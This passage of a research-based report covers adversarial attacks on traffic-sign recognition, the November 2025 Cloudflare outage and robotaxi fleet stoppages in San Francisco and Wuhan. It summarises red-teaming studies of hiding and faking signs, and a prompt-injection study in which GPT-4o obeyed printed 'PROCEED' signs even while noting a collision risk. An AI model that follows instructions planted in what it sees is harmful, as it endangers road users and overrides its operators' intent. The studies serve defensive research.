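faking: 1 − [(1 − *f*₁) × (1 − *f*₂) × … × (1 − *fₙ*)]^(*m*/*n*)

If an attack never works in the far half of the car's approach and always works in the near half, its average success rate is 50 per cent. But an attack with this pattern always fails if it is meant to hide a sign, because the car stores the sign before the attack starts working, and always succeeds if it is meant to fake one.

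As a simpler case, suppose a car gets 20 independent frames of a sign and needs only one to store it.

- An attack that hides the sign in 90 per cent of frames has to work 20 times in a row. The chance is 0.9^20, or about 12 per cent.
- An attack that fakes a sign in only 10 per cent of frames fails only if all 20 frames fail. The chance of that is again 0.9^20, so the attack succeeds in about 88 per cent of passes.

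Consecutive frames look alike, so they are not independent. If all 20 were identical, the success rates would be 90 and 10 per cent. A real car would fall between the independent and identical cases.

Wang and colleagues applied the hiding measure to the three attacks, using outdoor footage of printed signs and research models rather than the cars.

| Hiding attack | Frames, model used for design | Whole pass, same model | Frames, unfamiliar models | Whole pass, unfamiliar models |
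|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt's group | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| Jia and colleagues | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

The attack by Jia and colleagues, tested against the model used to design it, worked in 88.9 per cent of frames within 5 metres but in only 3.1 per cent between 15 and 20 metres.

The choice of measure can change which attack appears more successful. Zhao and colleagues designed a hiding attack and a faking attack. Frame by frame, the hiding attack was about three times as successful as the faking attack against the model used to design them. But over a whole pass, the faking attack succeeded 87.6 per cent of the time and the hiding attack 45.1 per cent.

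The formula also points to a limit of the rooftop tests. The number of chances to store a sign is inversely proportional to speed, so a car at 5 mph has six times as many as a car at 30 mph. In the 20-frame example, the slower car would get 120 frames, and the chance of hiding the sign would fall from 12 per cent to about three in a million. Some of the 28 failed combinations might therefore work at normal speed, and the two patterns that hid the stop sign from Car 2 did so under harder conditions than those on most roads.

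### Fake signs that resemble street art

The rooftop tests covered only hidden signs. A year later, *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested fake signs on two production cars. Its method, DiffSign, uses an image generator to draw a logo- or graffiti-like image, such as a ghost or a robot, and adjusts it until a model detects a particular road sign in it.

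The researchers printed the pictures as posters 60 centimetres square and drove each car past them ten times per scenario. The dashboards displayed a 5 km/h speed limit or a "children crossing" warning in 97 per cent of runs. After each run, they moved the car away and cleared its memory to avoid counting a stored sign twice.

This result fits the prediction that a car with a memory is easy to fool with a fake sign, but it does not prove that memory is the reason, because DiffSign is also a stronger attack on individual frames. In simulated scenes, DiffSign fooled eight detectors in 82.7 per cent of cases on average, compared with 17.0 per cent for the older faking attack by Zhao and colleagues, which worked well only on the model used to design it.

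DiffSign exploits a difference in how people and models recognise signs. People rely heavily on the word "STOP", while the model tested relies more on the red octagon. When the researchers removed the word from the description they gave the image generator, only 19 per cent of people's answers identified the result as a stop sign, but the model still detected one in 82 per cent of images. Removing the shape or the colour instead lowered the model's rate to 62 and 69 per cent respectively.

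The posters look less natural than the description suggests. In a survey of 121 people, 41 per cent thought the pictures were likely to appear in daily life, compared with 12 to 18 per cent for earlier attacks without the word "STOP".

An attack can work without visible marks. Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026), in *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, used near-infrared light, which cameras can register but people cannot see, and switched the pattern on remotely. They report high success against 12 models with two real signs, at distances of up to 20 metres, but did not test a production car's own system. A driver would see an intact sign and could still obey it, but passers-by would notice nothing to report or remove.

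### What defences achieve

Filters that look for suspicious patches work poorly against DiffSign because its pictures resemble ordinary objects. Ma and colleagues found that one filter, NutNet, cut the attack's success rate to 44 per cent but left the model able to detect only 4 per cent of real signs. Another filter, NAPGuard, preserved 97 per cent of real detections but let 83 per cent of the attacks through.

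Defences work better against the older stickers. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), researchers put patches of the type Eykholt's group invented on a real 35 mph sign and photographed it from four distances. Four ordinary models read the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases, and the same models trained with a new method did so in 12. The researchers had designed the patches using other models, so an attacker with access to the improved models might fool them more often.

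*AdROD* (2026) describes another defence, tested with a camera on a vehicle moving at 20 km/h. The paper reports that the defence recovered stop sign detections that an undefended model had missed. Like many such tests, this one used a research model. The paper also notes that a car would probably have to miss a sign over many frames before it broke a traffic rule.

### Signs with written instructions

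Some experimental driving systems use language models that can process images and read the words in them. This makes prompt injection possible, in which the model reads a sign correctly but wrongly follows it as an instruction. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested this on DriveLM, a research system that asks a model questions about a street scene and then selects an action. Signs tailored to the system changed its action to the attacker's choice in about 82 per cent of driving photographs with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and in about 55 per cent with an open model, InternVL.

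The wording and colour of a sign both affected whether the model followed it. The model ignored signs reading "Go Onward" and "Proceed" when asked about a crossing with pedestrians on it, but it followed "Proceed" after the researchers changed the sign's colours.

The researchers then tested printed signs with a small robot car in a university building, where another vehicle blocked its way. GPT-4o commanded the car to proceed in 4 per cent of images without a sign, 88 per cent with a sign on the obstacle, and 93 per cent with a sign beside it. In one answer, it noted that moving forward could cause a collision but still recommended doing so because the sign read "PROCEED ONWARD". According to UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026), the group plans to study ways of authenticating written instructions.

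Burbano and colleagues did not test a production car, and their results do not apply to a system that can only match signs to a fixed list, because such a system cannot interpret a sentence. The risk grows if car makers use a language model to choose manoeuvres, as some already do to command robots.

### From a wrong reading to a dangerous manoeuvre

A wrong reading endangers people only if it changes what the car or its driver does. If a driver-assistance system just displays the sign, the driver can usually see that the display is wrong and ignore it. In a self-driving car, other software tracks objects over time, plans a path and controls the brakes, and any of these steps may cancel an error or pass it on.

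Attacks often fail at this stage. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites an earlier study in which attacks that made the detector miss objects more than 70 per cent of the time still had no effect on the full driving system. Fake signs can fail too. *Dynamic Deception* (2026) tested patterns carried by groups of pedestrians, and in several cases the model often detected a stop sign but the vehicle did not stop.

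Other attacks do change how a vehicle moves. DiffSign caused an unnecessary stop in all ten runs of a driving simulation, while three older attacks caused none, mainly because the model recognised their fake signs too late. In earlier work, patterns on the road surface made a lane-keeping system steer the car out of its lane before a driver could react. *Beyond Crash* (2026) simulated an attacker who drives in front of a self-driving car and displays a series of patterns, adjusting them as the car responds. Not every pattern has to work, because the attacker can keep correcting the car's path. The car reached the attacker's chosen destination on 34 of 39 routes.

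Choi, Alfeld and Ma (2026) describe such drawn-out attacks mathematically in *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems*. They model a car as a set of states, such as keeping its lane, slowing, passing and parking. In each state, the attacker tries to trigger one action. If the trick works with probability *α*, and the car would otherwise take that action with probability *P*, the action happens with probability *α* + (1 − *α*)*P*. The method then finds the best trick in each state for a goal such as making the car stop as soon as possible.

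When an attack takes two steps, the first step most likely to work may not give the best chance of overall success. Suppose an attacker can make a car slow down 80 per cent of the time, but can then make it stop only 10 per cent of the time. The combined chance is 8 per cent. If the attacker can instead trigger a parking manoeuvre 40 per cent of the time, and can then make the car stop half the time, the combined chance is 20 per cent. The result also depends on the car's settings. A phantom obstacle may stop a cautious car, while a car tuned to keep moving drives around it.

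Choi and colleagues published this in November as work in progress. They assume the probabilities rather than measuring them, and they report no tests on cars. The method calculates how likely an attacker is to push a system into a chosen state, and how soon, but does not estimate injuries or other harm. It could still help engineers find which wrong readings matter most, because a sign reader that fails often may be less dangerous than one that fails rarely but just before a junction.

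### Interference on public roads

There appears to be no confirmed case of anyone using an adversarial sign or sticker against cars on a public road. Such an attack could go unnoticed, since investigators would have little reason to connect a crash with a sticker that looks like graffiti.

People do interfere with self-driving cars on purpose, but by simpler means than altering road signs. Tangermann (2026) reported on November 27, in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*, that a man in Denver has been stopping Waymo robotaxis by pulling in front of them and placing traffic cones around them. He also threw eggs at the cars on seven occasions in October. Waymo put the total cost of the incidents at about $2,000, and the district attorney's office declined to press charges because it had found no damage.

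The cars correctly recognise the cones and stop as their designers intended, so this is not an evasion attack and a better sign reader would not prevent it.

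## The Cloudflare outage of November 2025

On November 18, 2025, ChatGPT, X and many other websites displayed error pages for about three hours because of a fault in the data supplied to one AI model. Cloudflare, a San Francisco company that carries traffic for other companies' websites, uses the model to recognise automated visitors. The fault did not result from an attack.

### How Cloudflare scores visitors

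A browser that opens a site protected by Cloudflare connects to the nearest Cloudflare server instead of the site itself, as the information technology professor Mike Chapple explains in the Associated Press report by Chapman (2025), *Cloudflare outage impacts thousands, disrupting transit systems, ChatGPT, X and more*. That server holds copies of the site's pages, so they load quickly, and it absorbs floods of junk traffic. About 20 per cent of the world's websites use Cloudflare.

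Cloudflare also sells a feature called Bot Management. A bot is a program that visits websites automatically, for instance to copy their content or try stolen passwords. Each time a browser or program requests a page, a trained model gives the request a bot score. A low score means the request probably came from a bot. The site's owner decides how to handle low-scoring requests, for example by blocking them or requiring a test that only a person should pass.

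The model bases its score on *features*, which are individual traits of a request. One feature might be the number of requests the same address has sent in the past minute. A *feature file* lists the features the model should read, and in November 2025 there were about 60. Cloudflare generates a new file every five minutes and sends it to every machine in its network, because bot operators keep changing their tactics.

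### From a permission change to a crash

Cloudflare's chief executive published an account, *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, the same evening (Prince, 2025). According to Prince, the trouble began at 11:05 UTC, when engineers changed the permissions on the database that supplies the feature file. They wanted the database to check each user's access rights instead of running everyone's queries through a shared account. As a side effect, users could see descriptions of the underlying tables as well as the main ones.

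The program that builds the feature file queries the database for the name of every column in a certain table, but the query did not specify which set of tables to search. Before the change, only one set was visible, so the query returned each name once. Afterwards, it also returned the names from the underlying tables, so a list such as A, B, C became A, B, C, A, B, C.

Cloudflare's proxy, the software that handles its traffic, reserves memory for up to 200 features, and the bad file contained more. Prince says the file doubled in size, but doubling 60 features gives only 120, which would have fitted. Elsewhere he writes that the number of rows more than doubled, but he does not explain the rest of the increase.

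The proxy checked the file against the limit, but the next line of code did not handle a failed check. When the check failed, the program crashed instead of rejecting the file and keeping the previous one. Visitors then received an error page from any site whose traffic depended on the bot module.

### Three hours of diagnosis and repair

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers change the database permissions |
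| 11:20 or 11:28 | Errors begin (Prince gives both times) |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects the problem |
| 13:05 | Engineers move two internal services to an older proxy, which reduces the damage |
| 13:37 | The team is confident that the feature file is the trigger |
| 14:24 | Engineers stop the production of new files and test an old one |
| 14:30 | The old file is in place worldwide and most sites recover |
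| 17:06 | The last services recover |

The team needed about two hours to find the cause and less than an hour to remove it. The main difficulty was that the network kept recovering, which rarely happens with an internal error. Engineers were updating the database one part at a time, and the file was bad only if the query ran on an updated part. With half the parts updated, each new file would have had roughly an even chance of being bad, so the network could fail at 11:40 and work again at 11:45.

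An attack seemed a better explanation to Cloudflare's staff, who knew of a recent series of very large floods of junk traffic from a network of hijacked devices called Aisuru. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's equipment, coincidentally went down at the same time, and some of the team suspected that an attacker was targeting both the page and Cloudflare's own network. *Cloudflare outage disrupts public web services* reports that a spokesperson told Computer Weekly during the outage that the company had seen "a spike in unusual traffic". By 3:30 pm Cloudflare had named the oversized file as the cause and said there was no evidence of an attack.

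Cloudflare also depended on its own products. The login page of its customer dashboard uses Turnstile, a Cloudflare tool that checks whether a visitor is human. Turnstile had stopped loading, so customers who were not already logged in could not change their settings. After the repair, so many people tried to log in at once that the dashboard became unreliable again until about 15:30.

### The older proxy's score of zero

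Cloudflare was moving its customers from an old proxy to a new one at the time. Both read the same bad file, but only the new one crashed. The old proxy kept carrying traffic but failed to calculate bot scores, so it gave every request a score of zero, which indicates a bot.

The effect depended on each site's rules. Shops that blocked low-scoring visitors turned away real customers, while those that ignored the score were unaffected. This was a smaller failure, which is why the engineers moved services to the old proxy at 13:05. It was also harder to recognise, because zero is a normal score and an owner could easily mistake the blocked requests for bot traffic. Both proxies failed at the same time because they used the same input.

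### Which services went down

The affected services included X, ChatGPT, Shopify, Dropbox, Coinbase, the game *League of Legends* and Downdetector, a site where people report outages. Downdetector later ranked the year's largest outages by number of reports. MobileSyrup (2025) notes that Cloudflare's came not far behind a PlayStation outage, which drew 3.9 million reports. An Amazon cloud outage in October drew over 17 million. Cloudflare's count may be too low because Downdetector was down for part of the outage.

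The best-known estimate of the cost, from the research firm Forrester's *Cloudflare’s Outage*, puts the losses of all affected businesses above $250 million. It multiplies a company's revenue per minute by the minutes of downtime, about 210. Most of the total, possibly $170 million or more, is sales lost by merchants on Shopify, or about $810,000 a minute.

That multiplication counts a sale as lost even if the customer came back in the evening. If half of those customers did, the merchants' loss would be $85 million and the total about $165 million. Forrester calls its estimate conservative, but it is safer to treat it as an order of magnitude. Insurance claims are unlikely to provide a better figure. The analytics firm CyberCube said after the Amazon outage that most cyber policies pay only after a waiting period of 8 to 12 hours (Insurance Journal, 2025), and Cloudflare's main failure was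 much shorter.

### Hospitals, transport and city services

Public services reported trouble, mostly with websites. New Jersey Transit warned that parts of its digital services might be slow or unavailable. The French national railway, SNCF, told customers that some timetables might be out of date, as reported in the Star Tribune's *Cloudflare resolves outage that impacted thousands, ChatGPT, X and more*. Neither report mentions stopped trains. New York City's emergency management office said it had received reports that city services were affected, but did not say which ones.

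Two health care software suppliers recorded failures. *Cloudflare global outage*, a notice from the British clinic software company Carebit, describes intermittent errors for 86 minutes. It also mentions second-hand reports of widespread problems with internal systems and websites at some private hospital companies. In the United States, Luma Health's *Cloudflare Global Network issues* (2025) lists the company's patient website and its link to health records among the affected systems.

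None of these notices mentions a delayed treatment or an injury. Cloudflare's fault blocked connections to computers but left the computers running. In July 2024, by contrast, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers inside hospitals and led the hospitals to pause non-urgent surgery (Axios, 2025).

### Leaving Cloudflare as a fallback

Some companies bypassed Cloudflare by changing their entries in the domain name system, the internet's address book, so that visitors connected directly to the companies' own servers. *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), based on measurements by Cisco's network monitoring service, ThousandEyes, found that these changes began at about 11:48, when Cloudflare publicly acknowledged the problem. X switched at about 13:40 and returned to Cloudflare the next day. While X bypassed Cloudflare, the delay in reaching it from Tokyo rose from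 1.2 to 112 milliseconds, which few users would notice.

The more serious problem was the loss of protection. Aaron Turner of IANS Research told Krebs on Security (2025) that several well-known sites bypassed Cloudflare for about eight hours. Developers who had relied on it to block common attacks might have left weaknesses in their own code, and an attacker watching a site's DNS records, which direct its traffic, could see when it stopped using Cloudflare. Turner did not report a confirmed break-in. Other companies could not bypass Cloudflare, either because they could not reach the dashboard they needed to make the change or because Cloudflare also managed their DNS records.

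### Whether this was an AI failure

The bot model never scored the affected requests on the new proxy, and the zero scores on the old proxy did not come from the model. The model therefore made no error, and better training would not have prevented the failure.

The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, a software industry newsletter, treats the outage as an ordinary configuration fault that shows the danger of changing settings everywhere at once. There is good evidence for this view. Cloudflare (2025) reported that on December 5, 2025, before it had finished its repairs, another global change cut off customers who accounted for about 28 per cent of its web traffic for roughly 25 minutes. Engineers had switched off an internal testing tool while rushing out protection against a flaw in React, a popular framework for building websites, and no trained model was involved. According to Actuarial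 Review, an inadvertent configuration change had also disrupted Microsoft's content delivery network three weeks before the November outage.

The UK government's classification supports the same conclusion, since under it a weakness is an AI weakness only if it exists because of the model. A list of hand-written blocking rules, refreshed every five minutes and loaded by the same carelessly written code, could also have crashed the proxy.

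But the model was the reason Cloudflare was sending a new file to its whole network 12 times an hour. A detector that learns from current traffic quickly becomes outdated without fresh data, and each update could introduce an error. Cloudflare later described the event as "a failed rollout" of its machine learning classifier. Testing only the model's accuracy would have missed this risk, because the accuracy was fine. Checking the feature file for repeated names would have caught the fault before Cloudflare sent the file out.

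The more serious mistake was in the design around the model. A website can work without bot detection for an afternoon, yet the failure of bot detection stopped the delivery of pages, which customers cannot do without. Engineers call a system *fail-closed* if it blocks everything when a part breaks, and *fail-open* if it lets everything through. Failing closed is right for a login check. Cloudflare's login product, Access, did so during the outage, and nobody got into a protected application without authentication. Failing closed makes little sense for a bot score, because three hours of unblocked bots will usually do less harm than three hours without any visitors.

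### Repairs and how they have fared

Cloudflare (2025) published a repair plan called "Code Orange: Fail Small" on December 19. It puts the November failure at about two hours and ten minutes, an hour less than Prince's timeline, without explaining the difference. The plan's main point is that Cloudflare had released software in stages but not data. New software went first to employees' traffic, then to free customers, then to growing shares of everyone else, and the system reversed the release automatically if errors rose. Data files and settings skipped this process and reached the whole network within seconds. The code that crashed had presumably passed these stages, since it was harmless until an oversized file arrived.

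Cloudflare has since extended staged release to data files, using a new system called Snapstone. If the first stage carries 1 per cent of traffic and the system needs five minutes to detect a fault, a bad file would cause the equivalent of three seconds of total outage, compared with about three hours in November. However, staged release also slows the rollout of new defences against bots.

If a machine cannot read a new file, it now keeps the old one, and if it has no old one, it lets traffic through without the bot check. Cloudflare says that a safer default either where the proxy reads the file or where it calls the bot module would probably have prevented any effect on customers in November. The company also built emergency access routes for 18 internal services, and more than 200 staff practised using them on April 7, 2026.

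The repair work caused another outage on February 20, 2026. That day, engineers introduced an automatic task to replace a risky manual procedure for removing customers' internet addresses. Tuber and Trumic (2026) explain in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* that the task was supposed to request only the address blocks marked for deletion, but it left the marker's value empty, so the server returned every block. The task began deleting them all, and customers' services became unreachable. As in November, a query returned more than its author expected, and the next program acted on the result without checking it.

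This time the damage was limited, because the task worked through the blocks one after another. It had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306 when an engineer stopped it after 50 minutes. Recovery was slow, though. The system for quickly restoring an earlier state was not yet in use, and the last customers waited until 23:03, about five hours after the start. (Tuber and Trumic give the total as six hours and seven minutes, which does not match their own timeline.)

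Cloudflare finished the programme in April. In late October 2026, the February incident was still the most recent of Cloudflare's own outages in its published outage reports. Smaller faults have continued. On November 20, 2026, the dashboard had problems in the European Union, but these did not affect the delivery of websites, according to outages.live's *Cloudflare Dashboard and Cloudflare API service issues in EU region* (2026).

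The seven months without a similar outage are encouraging, but they are weak evidence that the repairs worked. Prince wrote that no other outage since 2019 had stopped most of Cloudflare's core traffic. If such failures happen at random about once every six years, the chance of seven months without one is about 90 per cent, even if the repairs had no effect. A case in which Snapstone stopped a bad file at the first stage would be better evidence, but Cloudflare's May announcement describes only what the system would do in that situation.

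## Robotaxi fleets that stopped in San Francisco and Wuhan

A robotaxi is a driverless taxi. Within four months, two companies each had many robotaxis stop on public roads in a single evening. In San Francisco on December 20, 2025, Waymo's cars waited at junctions during a power cut because too few staff were available to answer their requests for help. In the Chinese city of Wuhan on March 31, 2026, at least 100 cars run by the technology company Baidu stopped for reasons that have not been fully explained. Nobody has publicly blamed an attacker for either event. Waymo's cars correctly recognised that the traffic lights were out, so they did not make the kind of vision error that altered road signs cause.

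### How remote assistance works

When the software in a Waymo car is unsure how to proceed, it sends a question to a remote assistance agent. The agent sends back advice, which the software can accept or reject, but does not steer or brake the car. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one agent for every 43 cars. This ratio can work because agents do not watch the cars continuously and the cars normally need help at different times.

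Outsiders cannot check whether 70 is enough. For its report *Remote Back Seat Operators*, Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven US companies how often their cars need help, and all seven refused to say. The report also describes federal investigators' finding that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from an agent.

### The blackout of December 20

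A fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. In some cases, a car first requests confirmation that it is safe to go and waits at the junction until an agent answers. Waymo had introduced this precaution when its fleet was much smaller.

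Waymo (2026) describes the day in a filing to the state regulator. The first lights failed around noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above the usual level and answers began to slow. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm and started clearing its cars off the streets. The Voice of San Francisco reported from a city hearing in March that Waymo's managers had not cancelled trips sooner because they wanted riders to reach their destinations and because PG&E's estimates of when power would return were too optimistic.

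Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops, an average of about two per car, that lasted at least two minutes and met the regulator's definition of a car that cannot proceed without outside help. Several accounts, including KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), mistakenly reported these stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars. More than 96 per cent of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself, and staff or tow trucks had to retrieve roughly 60 cars.

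The 1,593 stops add up to at least 53 hours of standing time. Some had ordinary causes, such as a traffic jam, and Waymo has not said how long the stops lasted. In January its representative told the regulator that the number of stops was a trade secret, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), and Waymo released it three weeks later.

Experts initially suspected that the blackout had knocked out mobile networks and cut the cars off from the agents, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). In its filing, Waymo instead blamed the number of requests and did not mention lost connections. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, raised another possibility in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. He wrote that a company that sorts and assigns requests badly can create longer delays than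 a staff shortage alone. Waymo has not published enough data to show whether this happened.

### How the queue grows

Such a system can fail quickly. Take a hypothetical case in which the cars send 40 requests a minute and the agents can answer 10. The backlog grows by 30 a minute, so after ten minutes 300 cars are waiting. A car that joins the queue at that point waits half an hour while the agents answer the 300 requests ahead of it.

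If requests arrive at a rate *a* and staff answer them at a rate *s*, a request made *t* minutes into the surge waits

(*a*/*s* − 1) × *t*

minutes. Here *a*/*s* is 4, so each extra minute of the surge adds three minutes to the wait. The queue also outlasts the surge. If requests then drop to 5 a minute, the agents reduce the backlog by only 5 a minute and need an hour to clear it. A real queue would eventually level off, because a car that is already waiting sends no new requests, but by then much of the fleet is standing still.

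In this example, either doubling the staff or halving the number of requests would cut the half-hour wait to ten minutes. But halving requests would leave only 100 cars waiting, compared with 200 if the staff were doubled. Halving requests is also easier at short notice, since a company can change its cars' software in an evening but cannot train hundreds of agents that quickly.

At the March hearing, city supervisors objected that some of the agents work in the Philippines. Waymo's product director answered that their location had made no difference. He was probably right about the delay, because a message from an overseas agent takes about a tenth of a second longer, which hardly matters when the queue lasts minutes. The number of agents matters much more. Waymo could staff for the average number of questions as long as the cars' problems were unrelated, but the blackout gave hundreds of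 cars the same problem at once, like the shared fault in the example of 1,000 vehicles.

### Delays to ambulances and fire engines

At least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services that night, according to SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. The agency's summary does not include the patient's outcome. In January, Waymo had described the obstructions to the regulator as a "small number of instances".

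Waymo runs a telephone line for emergency crews who need a car moved. The city's dispatchers called it 31 times that night, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests from its cars had also slowed its answers on this line. The fallback for a stuck car therefore failed along with the system it backs up. Even when firefighters get through, a remote operator cannot always move the car. Emergency workers moved a Waymo themselves in two cases that night.

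Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually called Waymo's chief executive and asked the company to take its cars off the streets. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the stoppage looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That seems fair for the hour before Waymo suspended the service, since it could have acted sooner. But the rule that made cars wait at a junction was part of their design, and without it there would have been no backlog of confirmation requests.

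### The stoppage in Wuhan

Police in Wuhan began receiving reports at 8:57 pm on March 31 that cars from Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, were blocking roads, according to Caixin's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reported that a traffic officer put the number at 100 or more. Apollo Go had more than 1,000 cars in the city, and it is unclear whether the others kept working, were off duty, or also stopped but were not counted.

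Passenger Lu Guanggu told Wang (2026, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*) that his car stopped abruptly on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road. The app still showed the trip as active, and customer service did not answer his calls. After about half an hour, a recorded message in the car attributed the stop to a "network issue". He could have opened the doors, but stayed inside because of the heavy traffic beside him. A trip of about 20 minutes took nearly two hours. As compensation, Apollo Go offered him that ride and another one free, plus two 20-yuan vouchers.

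Videos showed that other drivers had run into the back of some of the stopped cars. Police said nobody was hurt.

The police statement gave the cause only as a suspected "system failure". Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, thought the cars had probably lost contact with Baidu's central computers, because a fault in the driving software was less likely to stop so many at once. The recorded message is consistent with his explanation. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a July commentary, states his explanation as fact and adds that the lost connection triggered a safety rule telling the cars to stop where they were, but it does not name a source.

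On April 2, a city transport official promised that the authorities would publish the findings of their investigation, but they do not appear to have done so. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reports that the cars returned to some outer districts of Wuhan in August after four months off the road, but that by September 5 Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or what it had repaired.

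If Zhu is right, extra staff would not have prevented the Wuhan stoppage, because Baidu's cars could not reach anyone. Waymo's agents could answer but had too many requests. To keep moving, Baidu's cars would have needed a second connection or software that could finish the manoeuvre offline.

### Why stopping is safe for one car and dangerous for a hundred

Engineers call the state a self-driving car should reach when it cannot continue its trip a *minimal risk condition*. For a single car with a faulty sensor, stopping is usually a good choice, because driving on could kill someone, while a stationary car on a city street mostly causes annoyance. Other traffic goes around it, and an agent or a tow truck soon deals with it.

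This reasoning depends on the rest of the traffic moving and help being available. Suppose a district has 1,000 junctions and an ambulance has to pass through 20 of them. A car that blocks one junction at random has a 2 per cent chance of being on the ambulance's route. If 100 cars block 100 different junctions at random, the chance that at least one is on the route is about 88 per cent, and the ambulance has fewer clear streets for a detour. The stopped cars also all need the same agents and tow trucks.

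Stopped robotaxis can also block one another, as Smith noticed in pictures from San Francisco. Smith points out that clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first. This is difficult if the company's software treats every car as independent.

Zhu says the cars in Wuhan should have pulled over instead of stopping in traffic lanes. Several US companies told Senator Markey's office that their cars typically pull over if they lose contact with the agents, though his report notes that this assumes a car can find a safe place without advice. Lu's car left the main carriageway only after the emergency call system responded, which suggests that the car could drive but its software prevented it from doing so unaided.

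Smith has argued for four years that the industry standard's definition of a minimal risk condition should include a minimum requirement. The standard classes a car as level 4 if it needs no human to take over within the conditions it is built for, and as level 3 if it needs one. In his view, a car that waits for help in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not wait, arguably belongs in level 3.

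Under a stricter rule against stopping, cars may occasionally crash, because Waymo's confirmation requests were meant to keep them from entering a junction at the wrong moment. Whether a car should wait or proceed depends on how many other cars are waiting, which it cannot judge from its own sensors, so the operator has to supply that information.

### Software fixes and the Fourth of July

Waymo's main repairs did that. By the end of January it had set up an alarm for sudden increases in requests about dead traffic lights, and a way to mark part of a city as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. The queue example suggests that the second change should help most. Waymo also told the March hearing that it had improved its staffing for large incidents, but would not say how many people it had added. It does not appear to have published results from a later blackout.

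On July 4, 2026, Waymo's cars got stuck in San Francisco again, this time with the traffic lights working. After the fireworks at the Golden Gate Bridge, dozens of them sat in heavy traffic near the Presidio, a large park beside the bridge. Some ran out of battery and needed towing, according to *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic* in The Machine Record, a register of robot incidents. Another Waymo caught fire after driving over fireworks. Nobody reported an injury.

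*Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (The Star, 2026) reports that human drivers were also stuck that night for more than three hours, so the robotaxis did not cause all of the congestion. But a car with a flat battery adds to congestion, and a remote agent's advice cannot move it. The blackout repairs did not help because they dealt only with dead traffic lights.

Waymo has had trouble fixing other faults across the fleet. In June it recalled nearly 4,000 cars after some had driven past closed ramps into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). This kind of recall is a software update that does not require a garage visit. Waymo had already suspended its freeway rides, which it gradually restored in August.

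Koopman attributes such problems partly to fleet size. He says in The Next Web's *Robotaxis are scaling faster than they can fix the problems* that a company with about a hundred cars can no longer ignore faults that used to be too rare to matter. A situation that each car encounters once in ten years happens about ten times a year in a fleet of 100 and almost once a day in a fleet of 3,000.

### Waymo's crash record

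The strongest argument for keeping these cars on the road is that they crash much less often than human drivers. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. The table shows the crash rates Waymo publishes for them.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
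| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

Waymo estimates that average human drivers would have had 841 more injury crashes over the same distance. Its cars had 93 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 86 per cent fewer that injured cyclists.

The Waymo figures come from crash reports that federal rules require, and they include crashes that were another driver's fault. The figures for human drivers come from police records in the same cities. Waymo's researchers leave out freeways. They also adjust for the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, because some streets are more dangerous than others.

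The researchers also scale up the police count of injury crashes because, by a federal estimate, 32 per cent of these crashes are never reported to the police. Without this adjustment, human drivers would have about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82 to about 74 per cent. The researchers don't adjust the figures for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes the comparison slightly unfair to Waymo.

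The figure for serious crashes is based on few cases. Waymo's percentages imply that its cars had about 3, compared with an expected 58 for human drivers over the same distance. Chance could have lowered such a small count, but even a true average of 9 would be about 85 per cent below the human figure.

Waymo produces these comparisons itself but lists the reports it used so that others can repeat the calculation. Quartz (2026) notes that the underlying research has passed peer review, but that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has mapped in advance. These limitations are unlikely to explain such a large advantage.

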